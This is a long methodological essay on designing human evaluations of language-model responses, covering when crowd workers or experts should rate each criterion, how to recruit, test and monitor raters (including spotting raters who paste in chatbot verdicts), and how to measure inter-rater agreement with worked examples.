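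There is indirect evidence of the same problem in law. For *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight students from other subjects each read about real civil cases for two minutes per case, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory on the plaintiff's behalf. Their messages were about equally long, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential, while the others included 68.1%. This doesn't measure how well the students would rate a text, but a person who leaves out a fact because it seems unimportant is unlikely to object when a ruling omits it.

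Model judges are not yet a good replacement for experts here. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether they could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. The judges' AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer higher than a random incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66, and guessing would achieve 0.5. Clinicians using the judges to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers.

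### Do crowd workers see surface faults?

POLLUX's principle also implies that crowd workers are reliable on qualities that need no special knowledge, but the evidence for this is weaker than expected. For example, the crowd workers in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* in effect gave the same impression of each summary four times, once for each criterion.

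The crowd workers disagreed with the experts even on fluency, which seems like a quality any reader can judge. The model judges disagreed with the experts too, but researchers trained simple programs, called probes, to predict the experts' scores from the judges' internal activations. On fluency, the predictions reached an agreement of between 0.42 and 0.60. Arbitrary scores would not be predictable, so the experts were probably responding to something real in the summaries that the crowd workers didn't notice or didn't count as fluency.

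Crowd workers may still be able to recognize a repeated paragraph, because repetition, unlike fluency, has a plain definition. For POLLUX, the criteria most at risk are therefore clarity and naturalness, which sound easy but leave the most to interpretation. A designer can reduce the risk by giving each crowd worker only one or two criteria, with a worked example for each score.

### When users can try the result

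Crowd votes agree with expert votes much better on program code. On the BigCodeArena platform, users compare two models' programs after running them. *BigCodeArena* (2025) sampled 470 of these sessions at random, and two programmers with more than five years' experience ran the same programs and voted without seeing the users' choices. One programmer agreed with the users in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%. The two programmers agreed with each other in 83.2%.

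The users' votes matched an expert's about as often as another expert's did. Agreement between experts is a better benchmark than a fixed threshold such as 80%, because experts also disagree. If crowd workers agree with experts on a criterion as often as experts agree with each other, paying for experts on that criterion gains very little.

Two things probably explain this result. Users could see whether a game started or a button worked without understanding the code. People who visit a website to compare programming models are also likely to know more about programming than the average crowd worker.

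But programmers have to rate the qualities that users can't judge by running a program. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) studies pairs of programs that both work but differ in commenting, modularity (how the code divides into separate parts), readability or complexity. These qualities matter to whoever has to change the code later.

The same reasoning applies to other finished work. A lay rater can check whether a spreadsheet opens and adds up the right column, but an accountant should judge whether that column should have included tax.

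### When readers want something else

When lay people and experts disagree, the lay people aren't always wrong. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by human writers with excerpts by models. They made 10,920 judgements, some on writing quality and some on how faithfully the excerpts followed a given style.

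The following results are for models that had only instructions and examples in the prompt. An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means a preference for the human writers.

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Preference on style (odds ratio) | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Preference on writing quality (odds ratio) | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Agreement on style | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Agreement on writing quality | 0.41 | 0.08 |

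The trained readers strongly preferred the human writers on both style and quality. The general readers had no clear preference on style and favored the models on quality, choosing the AI excerpt in 50% to 62% of comparisons depending on the model. They also agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. Three crowd workers therefore can't represent the general public's taste in fiction. It takes hundreds of readers to find even the average preference, and individual tastes vary widely around that average.

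*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) uses such differences to explain why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about AI fiction. In some, lay readers preferred AI texts, even to Shakespeare's, while in others experts consistently preferred human texts. The study finds that readers fall into two main groups with different tastes. One group, made up mostly of lay readers, likes varied vocabulary and texts that are easy to read, so their choices reflect what they want from a story rather than a failure to notice mistakes.

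Experts can also change their minds. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers compared human texts with texts by models fine-tuned on high-quality books. Some writers chose the AI text without knowing its source. After learning it, some of them questioned their standards for good writing, and many said they could no longer confidently recognize it. Designers should therefore treat expert evaluations of fiction as informed taste at a particular time, not as the correct answer that lay readers missed.

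*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers' scores for empathic replies with experts' scores in four datasets. The median agreement across the aspects of empathy was 0.33, and the crowd gave higher average scores on 18 of 21 aspects. The study suggests that the workers responded to the writer's apparent good intentions, while the experts scored what the reply expressed. If so, the two groups judged different things, and a clearer rubric might bring their scores closer.

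In a second study of emotional support, *What Users Cannot See* (2026), raters scored how far a response soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed what the user said. Agreement between two experts was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement, compared with 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 between pairs of lay raters. The gap is large, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the study used different agreement statistics for the two groups. Both groups agreed least on endorsement. Shared training lets experts apply a definition consistently, while lay raters rely on their own ideas of comfort.

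### Law, where nobody has compared both groups directly

The legal studies each cover only one group, and they support different conclusions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which requires candidates to draft a judgment. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, because they invented statutes or applied real ones to irrelevant points. The researchers warn that such texts can give people without legal training a "false sense of legal correctness", although they didn't test this on lay readers.

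In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Seabrooke et al., 2024), lay participants who didn't know where legal advice came from were more willing to act on a model's advice than on a lawyer's. In another experiment, participants told the two apart more often than chance.

Law professors can also prefer models' answers, so the preference in these results does not necessarily mean that lay people are fooled by fluent writing. Salinas (2026) reports an experiment with sixteen contracts professors from fourteen American law schools, who all teach from the same casebook. They wrote questions of the kind that students bring to office hours, answered them, and then judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between answers. The models' answers won about 75% of the time on average. The professors flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful, and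 12.1% of their colleagues'.

These studies use very different tasks. A short answer to a student's question needs a clear explanation of settled law, while a judgment has to cite the right provisions for a particular case. The models also differ, and their legal skill has improved quickly. So lay people's preference for a model's advice isn't, by itself, evidence that they are mistaken. Testing that would require giving lawyers and lay people the same answers, which none of these studies did.

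### Telling a missed error from a different preference

An average doesn't show whether a crowd worker gave a ruling a high score because they missed an error or because their taste differs from the expert's. A designer can often find out by telling the worker what the expert found and asking for a second score.

Suppose a crowd worker gives a ruling 2 for usefulness and a lawyer gives it 0. The lawyer writes that the ruling contains no order, so the landlord doesn't have to pay anything. If the worker lowers their score after reading this, they had missed an error. Suppose instead that the lawyer objected to the plain, informal wording. If the worker still gives a 2, the two want different things from a ruling.

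The rating form in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false statements in medical answers, works partly like this. A rater sees an excerpt from a chatbot's answer and comments from earlier reviewers who noticed problems. The rater chooses one of four verdicts: the excerpt contains incorrect information that would hinder the patient, it contains incorrect information too minor to matter, it contains no incorrect information, or the rater can't judge its accuracy without further research.

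The fourth option, which lets workers say they can't judge, is worth copying for any criterion that crowd workers might not be able to judge. Without it, a worker who doesn't know whether a dose is right must still choose a score, and will probably choose a good one because nothing looks wrong. The designer can also count how often workers choose this option. If a third of them can't judge a criterion, it needs an expert.

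When workers give their second scores, they may defer to the expert even if they disagree. To check, the designer can attach a trivial objection, such as a complaint about the font, to some of the responses. If workers lower their scores after those remarks too, they are obeying the expert and the second scores don't mean much. The method is also slow, but a designer needs it only for a sample of responses, preferably those on which the two groups disagreed most.

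If crowd workers miss errors on a criterion, the experts' scores should replace theirs, but if the two groups have different preferences, the designer should keep both sets of scores and report them separately. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* cites the argument, from earlier research, that disagreement between raters can reflect real differences in interpretation, which majority voting erases. Averaging crowd workers' scores with experts' scores also erases these differences. The argument applies to questions of interpretation, such as whether a poem is moving, but not to questions of fact, such as whether a statute exists.

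Some cases mix personal preference with questions for an expert. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) asked people in urban India to choose between two chatbots, on three occasions each. Verity gave more accurate advice and wouldn't prescribe medicine. Max behaved more like the doctors participants knew. A majority of 54% preferred Max, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Several participants felt that a consultation without a prescription had no value, and one said that a parent has to give a sick child something. These people knew what they wanted and weren't careless readers, but part of what they wanted rested on a medical belief that a doctor might correct, namely that a sick child needs medicine.

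### Are lay raters the real audience?

The main argument for lay raters is that most responses are for lay people. A dietitian can't say whether a stranger will understand a meal plan, because the dietitian already knows what it means. Experts also forget practical limits. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, lay users wanted to know whether the recommended food would fit their budget. Their criteria were generally about using the advice straight away, while the experts' were about its long-term value. Accurate advice also does no good if people ignore it, as many of the Indian participants might have ignored Verity's.

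However, crowd workers aren't really the audience, because they didn't ask the question and the answer won't affect them. A tenant who needs a deposit back will read a ruling more carefully than a worker who has to score forty rulings in a morning. Lay people also differ from each other, so the choice of workers can decide the result. In the Indian study, participants with more education chose the accurate chatbot 64% of the time, and those with less education chose it 28% of the time. Separate panels drawn from these two groups would have reported clear but opposite preferences.

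Usefulness is especially hard for lay raters to judge because it depends on what happens when someone uses the response. A letter demanding money from a landlord is useful if the landlord pays. A crowd worker reading the letter can only guess whether that will happen, and will guess wrong if it cites a law that doesn't exist. This is a problem for POLLUX, which counted crowd ratings of usefulness together with the experts' ratings.

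Lay raters are also a poor substitute for experts if the aim is only to save money, and the good reason to hire them is to learn what lay people think. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used texts that human coders had classified for 14 published papers, and had crowd workers and language models classify them again. The models agreed with the original coders better than the crowd workers did for 11 of the 14 papers, with average agreement of 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowd. Classifying texts isn't the same as rating a model's responses, but anyone who wants a cheap approximation of expert judgement should try a model judge first.

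The two groups can rate responses in sequence. Experts first score accuracy, safety and completeness. Lay raters then score clarity and usefulness after reading a short note on any serious fault the experts found. To learn how appealing a bad answer is, a designer can withhold the note from half of the lay raters. The difference between the two halves' scores measures how far the response misleads people, which may be the most important result for a company that plans to offer legal or medical advice.

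*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) uses the simpler alternative of giving each group its own criteria. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the same answers from three models to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians scored medical accuracy, logical consistency, completeness, urgency and potential harm, and the lay raters scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice. This uses both groups' time well, but they share no criterion, so if they prefer different models, nobody can tell whether the lay raters missed something or just judged different qualities. Adding one shared criterion, with a separate average for each group, would help.

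### Which raters for which criteria

To decide who should score a criterion, a designer can first ask whether an untrained person could see the fault. The studies suggest also asking whether a response could be faulty because it leaves something out, and whether crowd workers and experts might want different things from a response. The table applies all three questions. If it is still unclear who should score a criterion, the designer can have both groups score the same trial batch, and use crowd workers if they agree with the experts about as often as the experts agree with each other.

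| Criterion | Raters | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, stray characters, unreadable output | Crowd workers | Anyone who reads the response can see the fault |
| Refusal | Crowd workers, then an expert | Workers can spot a refusal, but an expert should decide whether a legal or medical one was justified |
| Meeting the request | Crowd workers or experts | Workers can check a word limit or a number of examples; "the usual protections" needs a lawyer |
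| Spelling, grammar, word choice | Editors | Ordinary readers overlook many mistakes |
| Facts, terminology, sources | Domain experts | Lay raters miss errors, and may miss more in some models' responses than in others' |
| Missing information, safety | Domain experts | Nothing in the text warns a lay reader |
| Whether a program or file works | Anyone who can run it | Give the rater a list of things to try |
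| Whether code is easy to maintain | Programmers | The quality doesn't show when the program runs |
| Clarity | Crowd workers who resemble the intended readers | Experts understand the subject too well to notice what is unclear |
| Formatting, naturalness | Crowd workers | Give each worker few criteria, with an example for every score |
| Rhyme, meter, imitation of an author | Literary experts | The rater has to know the form or the author |
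| Creativity, literary quality | Both, with separate averages | Trained and general readers have different tastes |
| Empathy | Both, with separate averages | Experts can apply a definition, and lay people can say how a reply feels |
| Usefulness, general impression | Both, with separate averages | Tell the lay raters about serious faults first |

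## Recruiting, training and checking the raters

If lawyers are to rate legal form, the designer has to find ones who know the field, apply the rubric as written, and read the fortieth ruling as carefully as the first. Martynov and colleagues selected, trained and tested their raters before the main rating began.

### Selection

Martynov and colleagues asked for candidates with a relevant education and professional practice, for example as working writers, published scientists or lawyers with substantial caseloads. Candidates also had to use language models and know roughly how developers fine-tune them, which means training them further on chosen examples. Ideally, they had written such examples themselves.

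Raters who use language models daily know that the models can invent court cases, and will check a citation that looks perfect. But they are no longer ordinary users, and are more likely than most to have a chatbot open while rating. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to imitate the people who wrote its examples, so if any of the raters had written examples for GigaChat, they were scoring imitations of their own style. A designer can ask candidates which developers they have worked for and not assign them those developers' models.

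Many designers can't check a candidate's career, so they rely on what candidates say about themselves. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested how useful these self-reports are. Raters read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to a group, to anyone of a certain kind (as in "any tenant who loses their key"), or to one particular person. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Most raters came from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies.

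| Raters | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers who listed skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Prolific workers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with high marks in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

Both groups of workers were native English speakers, while nearly all the students were not. Claiming expertise made no difference. Hartmann suspects that workers did not take "English language" to mean linguistics, and a person could reasonably tick it because they speak English well. The students' lead is less certain because there were only seven students, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.104), and two of them had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which is close to the subject of the test.

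Requiring a relevant degree narrows the pool of raters, but it doesn't guarantee that they have the skill a task needs. For *M2-Verify* (2026), Ansari, Zhang and colleagues recruited 92 experts on Prolific to judge whether a scientific figure supports a claim. Raters of medical claims needed a graduate degree in medicine, nursing or health sciences, and the others needed one in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They averaged about 2,524 approved submissions on the platform, which is evidence that they were used to online tasks but not that they could read a scan. One sample question shows two CT scans taken eight months apart and a claim that the disease is stable. A nurse or a public health graduate could pass the filter without ever interpreting a CT scan.

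In a study by Ansari and colleagues, two experts judged each of 200 claims without seeing the official answer. They agreed on 79.6% of the general science claims and 65.4% of the medical ones. If "supported" and "refuted" were about equally common and raters seldom chose "cannot verify", they would agree about half the time by chance. Corrected for that, agreement is about 0.59 in general science and 0.31 in medicine. The paper calls the agreement substantial in both fields, which is generous for medicine, and attributes the lower figure to the difficulty of medical images. A screening filter that let in people without the right training would have produced the same result. A short test on scans with confirmed findings could have distinguished between these explanations.

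### Training and calibration

For every criterion, the POLLUX panels collected texts that were plainly good, plainly bad or hard to judge, and used them to show new raters how to score. They added short instructions on how to reason about the hard ones. The hard texts deserve the most effort, because few lawyers would disagree about an obvious case, such as a ruling with half its parts missing. If a ruling has every required part but orders the wrong person to pay, the instruction might say that this is an error of fact and should not lower the score for legal form.

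Martynov and colleagues asked 89 of their raters to name the most important, the easiest and the most difficult criteria, and found that the most important ones were often the hardest to judge. A designer can ask raters the same questions after a trial batch and spend the training time on the criteria they find difficult.

Experts marked each of the 720 trial responses green, yellow or red for quality, added comments, and noticed shared clichés such as "whitened knuckles". The raters also looked through these responses before the main rating, so that they would not reward the clichés as creativity.

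This calibration makes raters harsher than ordinary readers, who may see the phrase only once. It suits a literature panel judging a model's originality, but is unsuitable for a panel meant to represent ordinary readers.

The sample included the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that POLLUX tested, Llama 3.1 405B, and an earlier version of GPT-4o, but not o1 or any of the three Russian models. The raters therefore had practice in spotting the habits of some competitors but not others. This probably did little damage, because the clichés were common to nearly all the models, but it would be fairer to calibrate on all the models in the comparison or on none.

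### What an examination selects for

In the examination, candidates scored responses for which their field's supervisor had prepared reference scores and comments. The pass mark was a match of 0.7. Where a candidate's score differed from the reference, the supervisor read the candidate's reasons to judge how serious the difference was.

Martynov and colleagues don't say how many questions there were, and the number matters a great deal. The table shows the chance of reaching 70% for candidates who would match the supervisor on 60% or 80% of all possible questions.

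| Candidate's true match with the supervisor | Passes with 10 questions | Passes with 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 10% |
| 80% | 88% | 97% |

The models' average scores for the absence of repetition were all close to 2, the maximum, so a candidate who gave every response a 2 would match nearly every reference score on a random sample. The examination therefore needs a sample in which about half the responses deserve a 0 or a 1.

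A long, balanced examination is reliable, but it may reliably select people who share the supervisor's taste. Suppose half the candidates for the literature panel like what the supervisor likes and match 80% of the reference scores, while the other half prefer a different kind of prose and match 60%. According to the table, a 50-question examination would admit 97% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the first group would make up 91% of the panel. The panel's members would then agree with each other more often than the candidates would have. Readers would take this as a sign of a clear rubric, when agreement was higher because the examination had removed the people who disagreed.

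POLLUX's experts accept that some disagreement between raters is legitimate. Even the panels for science and for problems in science and mathematics wrote that scores depend partly on a rater's knowledge and point of view.

When a candidate's scores don't match the reference scores, reading the candidate's reasons helps somewhat, because a supervisor can pass someone who defends an unusual score well. But the supervisor who judges the defence also set the reference scores. It would be safer to have two or three experts score the examination independently and accept any score that one of them gave. Subjective criteria such as general impression have no correct score, so the examiner can instead check whether the candidate's reason points to something in the text.

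Sometimes the reference scores are wrong. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but they also gave a general rule under which such words would refer to anyone of a kind. Many raters followed the general rule. Accepting their answer on the three affected questions raised the average of the best raters from 78.5% to 79.7%. The change is small, but an exam with many such questions would fail people for applying the general rule. If many good candidates miss the same question, the examiner should check the reference score first.

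*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested crowd workers on four easy examples, on which earlier raters had strongly agreed. In one, a speaker says that a $100 payment for getting vaccinated came at a good time, and the label is "Support Incentives". A test like this removes people who haven't understood the task without excluding people for honest disagreement, but it can't show who handles difficult cases well. For criteria that depend on taste, easy questions make a better entrance test, and hard examples are better used in training.

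### Checks during the work

POLLUX's raters did not know which model had written a response. Even with the model's name hidden, a response may contain remarks that identify the model, so someone has to find and remove them.

Raters also shouldn't see the expected answer before they give their own. In a later phase of *M2-Verify*, different raters saw 1,295 claims with their official labels and said whether each label was right. They accepted 79.2% of the labels in general science, almost the same as the earlier agreement between raters. In medicine they accepted 84.9%, while agreement without the label had been 65.4%. Acceptance and agreement measure different things, and Ansari and colleagues attribute the rise to the fact that checking a label is easier than choosing one. But the rise occurred only in the field where raters had been unsure, which suggests that some of them deferred to the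 label. POLLUX showed its raters an expert's answer alongside some responses, which carries a similar risk. The rating form can avoid this by asking for a score before showing the expert's answer.

Hidden test items show whether raters are paying attention. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of online posts about well-being, three posts in every bundle of 30 told the rater which label to choose. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who failed two of the three. These items don't test judgement, and any current language model would pass them.

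In Hartmann's study, four of each rater's 48 comments were hidden checks that made sense only to someone who opened the discussion they came from. Hartmann excluded everyone who did worse than chance on these four and kept the better half of the rest. This removed 23 of the 41 workers who had claimed expertise and five of the seven local students. Judging by the published scores, those five students averaged at least 76% overall, well above the typical worker.

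Four items are too few to screen raters reliably. A rater does worse than chance by getting none or one of the four right. A rater who guesses has a 41% chance of passing this check, and a careful rater who gets 70% of such items right has an 8% chance of failing it. A designer can spread more of these items over the whole job and judge raters on the running total.

When raters score several criteria, outputs with planted faults make good hidden items for checking them. For example, the designer can take a sound court ruling, delete the court's order and check that the score for legal form falls. If the same rater also lowers the score for grammar, their impression of one criterion has affected their score on another.

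The time a rater takes is useful evidence of whether they read the text, but only in relation to the text's length. A 600-word ruling takes two or three minutes to read, so a first score after 30 seconds is suspicious. A fifth score on the same ruling may need no more than 30 seconds because the rater has already read it, so it makes sense to time the whole response instead of each criterion.

Raters become less careful as they tire, and their standards can shift without their noticing. Hartmann limited the job to about an hour, let raters take breaks, showed them their progress, and gave each of them the comments in a different order. Random order spreads a gradual change in strictness evenly over the models, so it doesn't favor any of them. To measure the change, a designer can have raters score some early responses again weeks later without telling them. If a rater's two scores typically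 differ by about 0.6 points, a designer can detect only an average shift of about 0.27 points or more with 20 repeated responses. Pooling the repeats from a panel of five would lower this to about 0.12.

### Raters who ask a language model

A rater can paste the response into a chatbot and submit its verdict. The results then include a model's opinions labelled as human judgement. POLLUX gives an idea of the harm, because Martynov and colleagues had GPT-4o score some of the task types that the experts also scored.

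| Model that wrote the responses | Experts' average | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.569 | 1.738 |
| o1 | 1.541 | 1.750 |
| GPT-4o | 1.404 | 1.700 |
| GigaChat | 1.398 | 1.665 |
| YandexGPT | 1.333 | 1.530 |
| T-Pro | 1.300 | 1.756 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.295 | 1.659 |

The experts ranked T-Pro sixth, while GPT-4o ranked it first. If the experts had taken just 13% of their scores from GPT-4o, T-Pro would have overtaken YandexGPT. Newer models may judge more like people, but raters who used them would still spoil any evaluation meant to test model judges, because it would partly compare one model with another.

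Estimates of how many participants use language models to answer vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants in a Prolific study without protective measures copied or pasted text. Copying isn't proof of using a model, so 45% is best read as an upper limit for that study, though it would not include agents that don't need a clipboard. In a survey described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two-thirds of participants said they had never used a model to help answer open-ended questions, a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did very often. Participants may well underreport something they regard as cheating.

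Asking raters not to use AI helps a little. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* cites research in which a request with an explanation cut AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. According to Prolific, combining disabled copy and paste with showing the text as an image nearly halved AI use. Images are awkward for long responses, and many current models can read them.

In the Stanford survey, the most common reason people gave was needing help to express their thoughts. A rating form can remove much of that need by accepting notes in plain words. Short notes, like those in POLLUX, also make pasted text easier to spot. The experts' reasons averaged about ten words, while DeepSeek-R1's reasons, written when it scored responses for the training data, averaged between 64 and 112 words depending on the tier. If a rater's comments suddenly grow from ten words to ninety, their work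 should be checked. This check would miss a rater who asks a chatbot only for the score and types a few words.

Some platforms now detect AI-written answers automatically. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes a tool, introduced in May 2025, that tracks more than 15 kinds of behavior, such as pasting and switching between browser tabs. Prolific reports that 98.7% of the answers the tool flagged came from AI (its precision) and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest answers. If both figures come from one test, at least 31% of the answers in that test must have been AI-written. Precision falls when fewer answers come from AI. If only 7% do and the tool catches all of them, then out of every 1,000 answers it flags 70 correctly and about 6 wrongly, so about one flagged answer in fourteen is honest.

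The tool also works poorly for criteria that require research. Prolific warns that it can falsely flag raters when copying or switching tabs is a legitimate part of the task. A lawyer who checks a statute has to leave the page, and a designer would not want to discourage that. The designer could build a search of the relevant laws into the rating form, or use the tool only for criteria like naturalness, which need no research.

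AI agents that operate a web browser are harder to stop because they can fill in a form without copying anything. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* blocked the agent software its researchers knew about, and Prolific added a separate check for bots in February 2026. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* suggests watching for a mouse pointer that jumps straight from one place to the next. It also advises recording only how people enter text, never sensitive content, and checking any method that uses IP addresses against EU data protection rules. Stopping agents will probably get more difficult, as the title of the September 2026 paper *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* suggests. When an evaluation's results matter, a small panel whose members a supervisor knows and can question about their scores is safer than a large anonymous one.

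A designer should decide in advance what to do with the ratings of a worker who comes under suspicion. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who use crowd workers, has separate questions about how they dealt with the suspected worker and with the data, and the answers can differ. One reasonable rule is to set the ratings aside, have someone else score the same responses, and ask the rater to explain a few of the scores in a call. A rater who did the work should be able to point to the sentence that led them to take off a point.

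## Deciding how many ratings are needed and measuring agreement

A second lawyer's score for the same court ruling can expose a mistake or a vague rubric, but it takes as long as the first, and that time could go to scoring another ruling. The designer therefore has to choose how much the lawyers' assignments overlap, and needs a measure of agreement that is comparable across different amounts of overlap.

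### The overlap in POLLUX

| Criteria | Raters per response |
|---|---|
| Unreadable output, refusal | 5 |
| General impression, usefulness | 5 |
| The six criteria that only crowd workers rate | 3 |
| Literacy, speech errors, meeting the request | 2 |
| Domain-specific and task-specific criteria | 2 |
| Code, science and mathematics problems | 1 |

General impression and usefulness got five raters because opinions on them vary so much that an average of two or three would be unstable.

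The last row is partly an inference. Martynov and colleagues list an overlap of two for the code and science criteria in one table, but write in the captions of two others that a shortage of specialists left these tasks with no overlap. The captions are more likely to be right, because several of these criteria have a published agreement of exactly 1.0, the value a single rater always produces.

The other rows describe a plan that the raters did not fully carry out. The thirteen criteria that apply to every response call for 44 ratings per response, or 506,000 for all 11,500 responses. The researchers collected 489,375 ratings, even counting those on the domain-specific and task-specific criteria. A designer should therefore publish the number of ratings each response actually received.

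### Verdict Confidence

POLLUX measures agreement with Verdict Confidence, the share of raters who chose the most common score. If five raters give 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2, the value is 0.6. Martynov and colleagues preferred it to the established measures because it is easier to interpret. They call values below 0.60 poor and comparable to random scoring, 0.60 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.85 good, and anything higher excellent. The average across all criteria is 0.88.

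This measure is easy to interpret for one response, but its averages are not comparable when the number of raters per response varies. Two raters who pick 0, 1 or 2 at random give the same score a third of the time, which produces a value of 1, and otherwise the value is 0.5. The average is 0.67, which the researchers would label moderate agreement.

| Raters | Average value if they score at random | Lowest possible value |
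|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

To compare criteria, a designer can rescale each value so that random scoring gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1:

rescaled value = (value − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Criterion | Raters | Verdict Confidence | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| General impression | 5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Usefulness | 5 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
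| Formatting | 3 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Quality of dialogues | 2 | 0.752 | 0.26 |
| Creativity | 2 | 0.764 | 0.29 |

After rescaling, raters agree more on general impression and usefulness than on creativity and dialogue, which only experts in the field scored. General impression and usefulness are considered the most subjective criteria partly because five raters scored them instead of two.

With two raters, Verdict Confidence is halfway between 1 and the share of responses given identical scores. So the value of 0.764 for creativity means that the two experts gave the same score on only 53% of responses.

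Rescaling doesn't help when nearly all responses deserve the same score. The "absence of repetition" criterion has a Verdict Confidence of 0.99, but three raters would get the same value if they never read the responses and each entered 2 at random 99% of the time and 1 otherwise. We can't tell from the published figure whether the crowd workers noticed the same repeated paragraphs.

Verdict Confidence also ignores the size of a disagreement. The scores 1, 2, 2 and the scores 0, 2, 2 both give 0.67, although in the second group one rater thought the response was inadequate and the other two thought it was excellent.

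These faults matter most when researchers use the measure to evaluate a model judge. Martynov and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen expert with a model and recalculated the value. The scores from M-Prometheus-14B, a small model judge, had almost no relation to the experts' and often fell outside the scale. The value was still 0.684, compared with 0.888 for the experts alone, because the remaining experts agreed with each other. The useful range is so narrow that GPT-4o could differ substantially from the experts even though its value, 0.867, is close to theirs.

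### Correcting for chance

The established measures compare observed agreement with the agreement raters would reach by chance. They define chance differently, so they can give very different results on skewed scores.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

To find the expected disagreement, the analyst pools all the scores and calculates how often two drawn at random would differ. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they disagree as much as random pairing would produce, and negative when they disagree more than that. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

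Gwet's AC1 starts from the observed agreement, meaning the share of pairs of scores that match:

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gwet's chance agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over the points on the scale, divided by the number of points minus one, where p is the share of all ratings at that point. If raters use three points equally often, this gives 1/3. If they nearly always use the same point, it is close to 0. Gwet designed it this way because he reasoned that raters who nearly always give the same score are probably not guessing.

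Suppose two raters score ten rulings on two criteria:

| Ruling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, rater A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Repetition, rater B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Legal form, rater A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal form, rater B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

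On each criterion the raters agree about eight rulings out of ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.20.

The pool of repetition scores contains eighteen 2s and two 1s. Two scores drawn from it differ with probability (2 × 18 × 2) / (20 × 19), or 0.19, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.19, or −0.06. The 2s and 1s make up 0.9 and 0.1 of the pool, so the chance agreement for AC1 is (0.09 + 0.09) / 2, or 0.09. AC1 is then (0.80 − 0.09) / 0.91, or 0.78.

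For legal form, the pool contains seven 0s, six 1s and seven 2s. Two scores drawn from it differ with probability 0.70, and the observed disagreement is 0.20, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.70, or 0.71. AC1 uses a chance agreement of 0.33, which gives 0.70.

| Measure | Repetition | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | 80% | 80% |
| Verdict Confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.06 | 0.71 |
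| Gwet's AC1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Alpha and AC1 lead to the same conclusion about legal form but opposite conclusions about repetition. Alpha is low for repetition because each rater marked one ruling as repetitive and they chose different ones, so the scores are useless for finding repetitive rulings. AC1 is high because the raters still agreed on most rulings.

Real evaluations show the same gap. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), raters judged the response complete in only 11.8% of cases. For this question, Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does, was 0.411, while AC1 was 0.846. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one rater gave the same answer every time. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting the plain percentage of identical scores alongside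 alpha.

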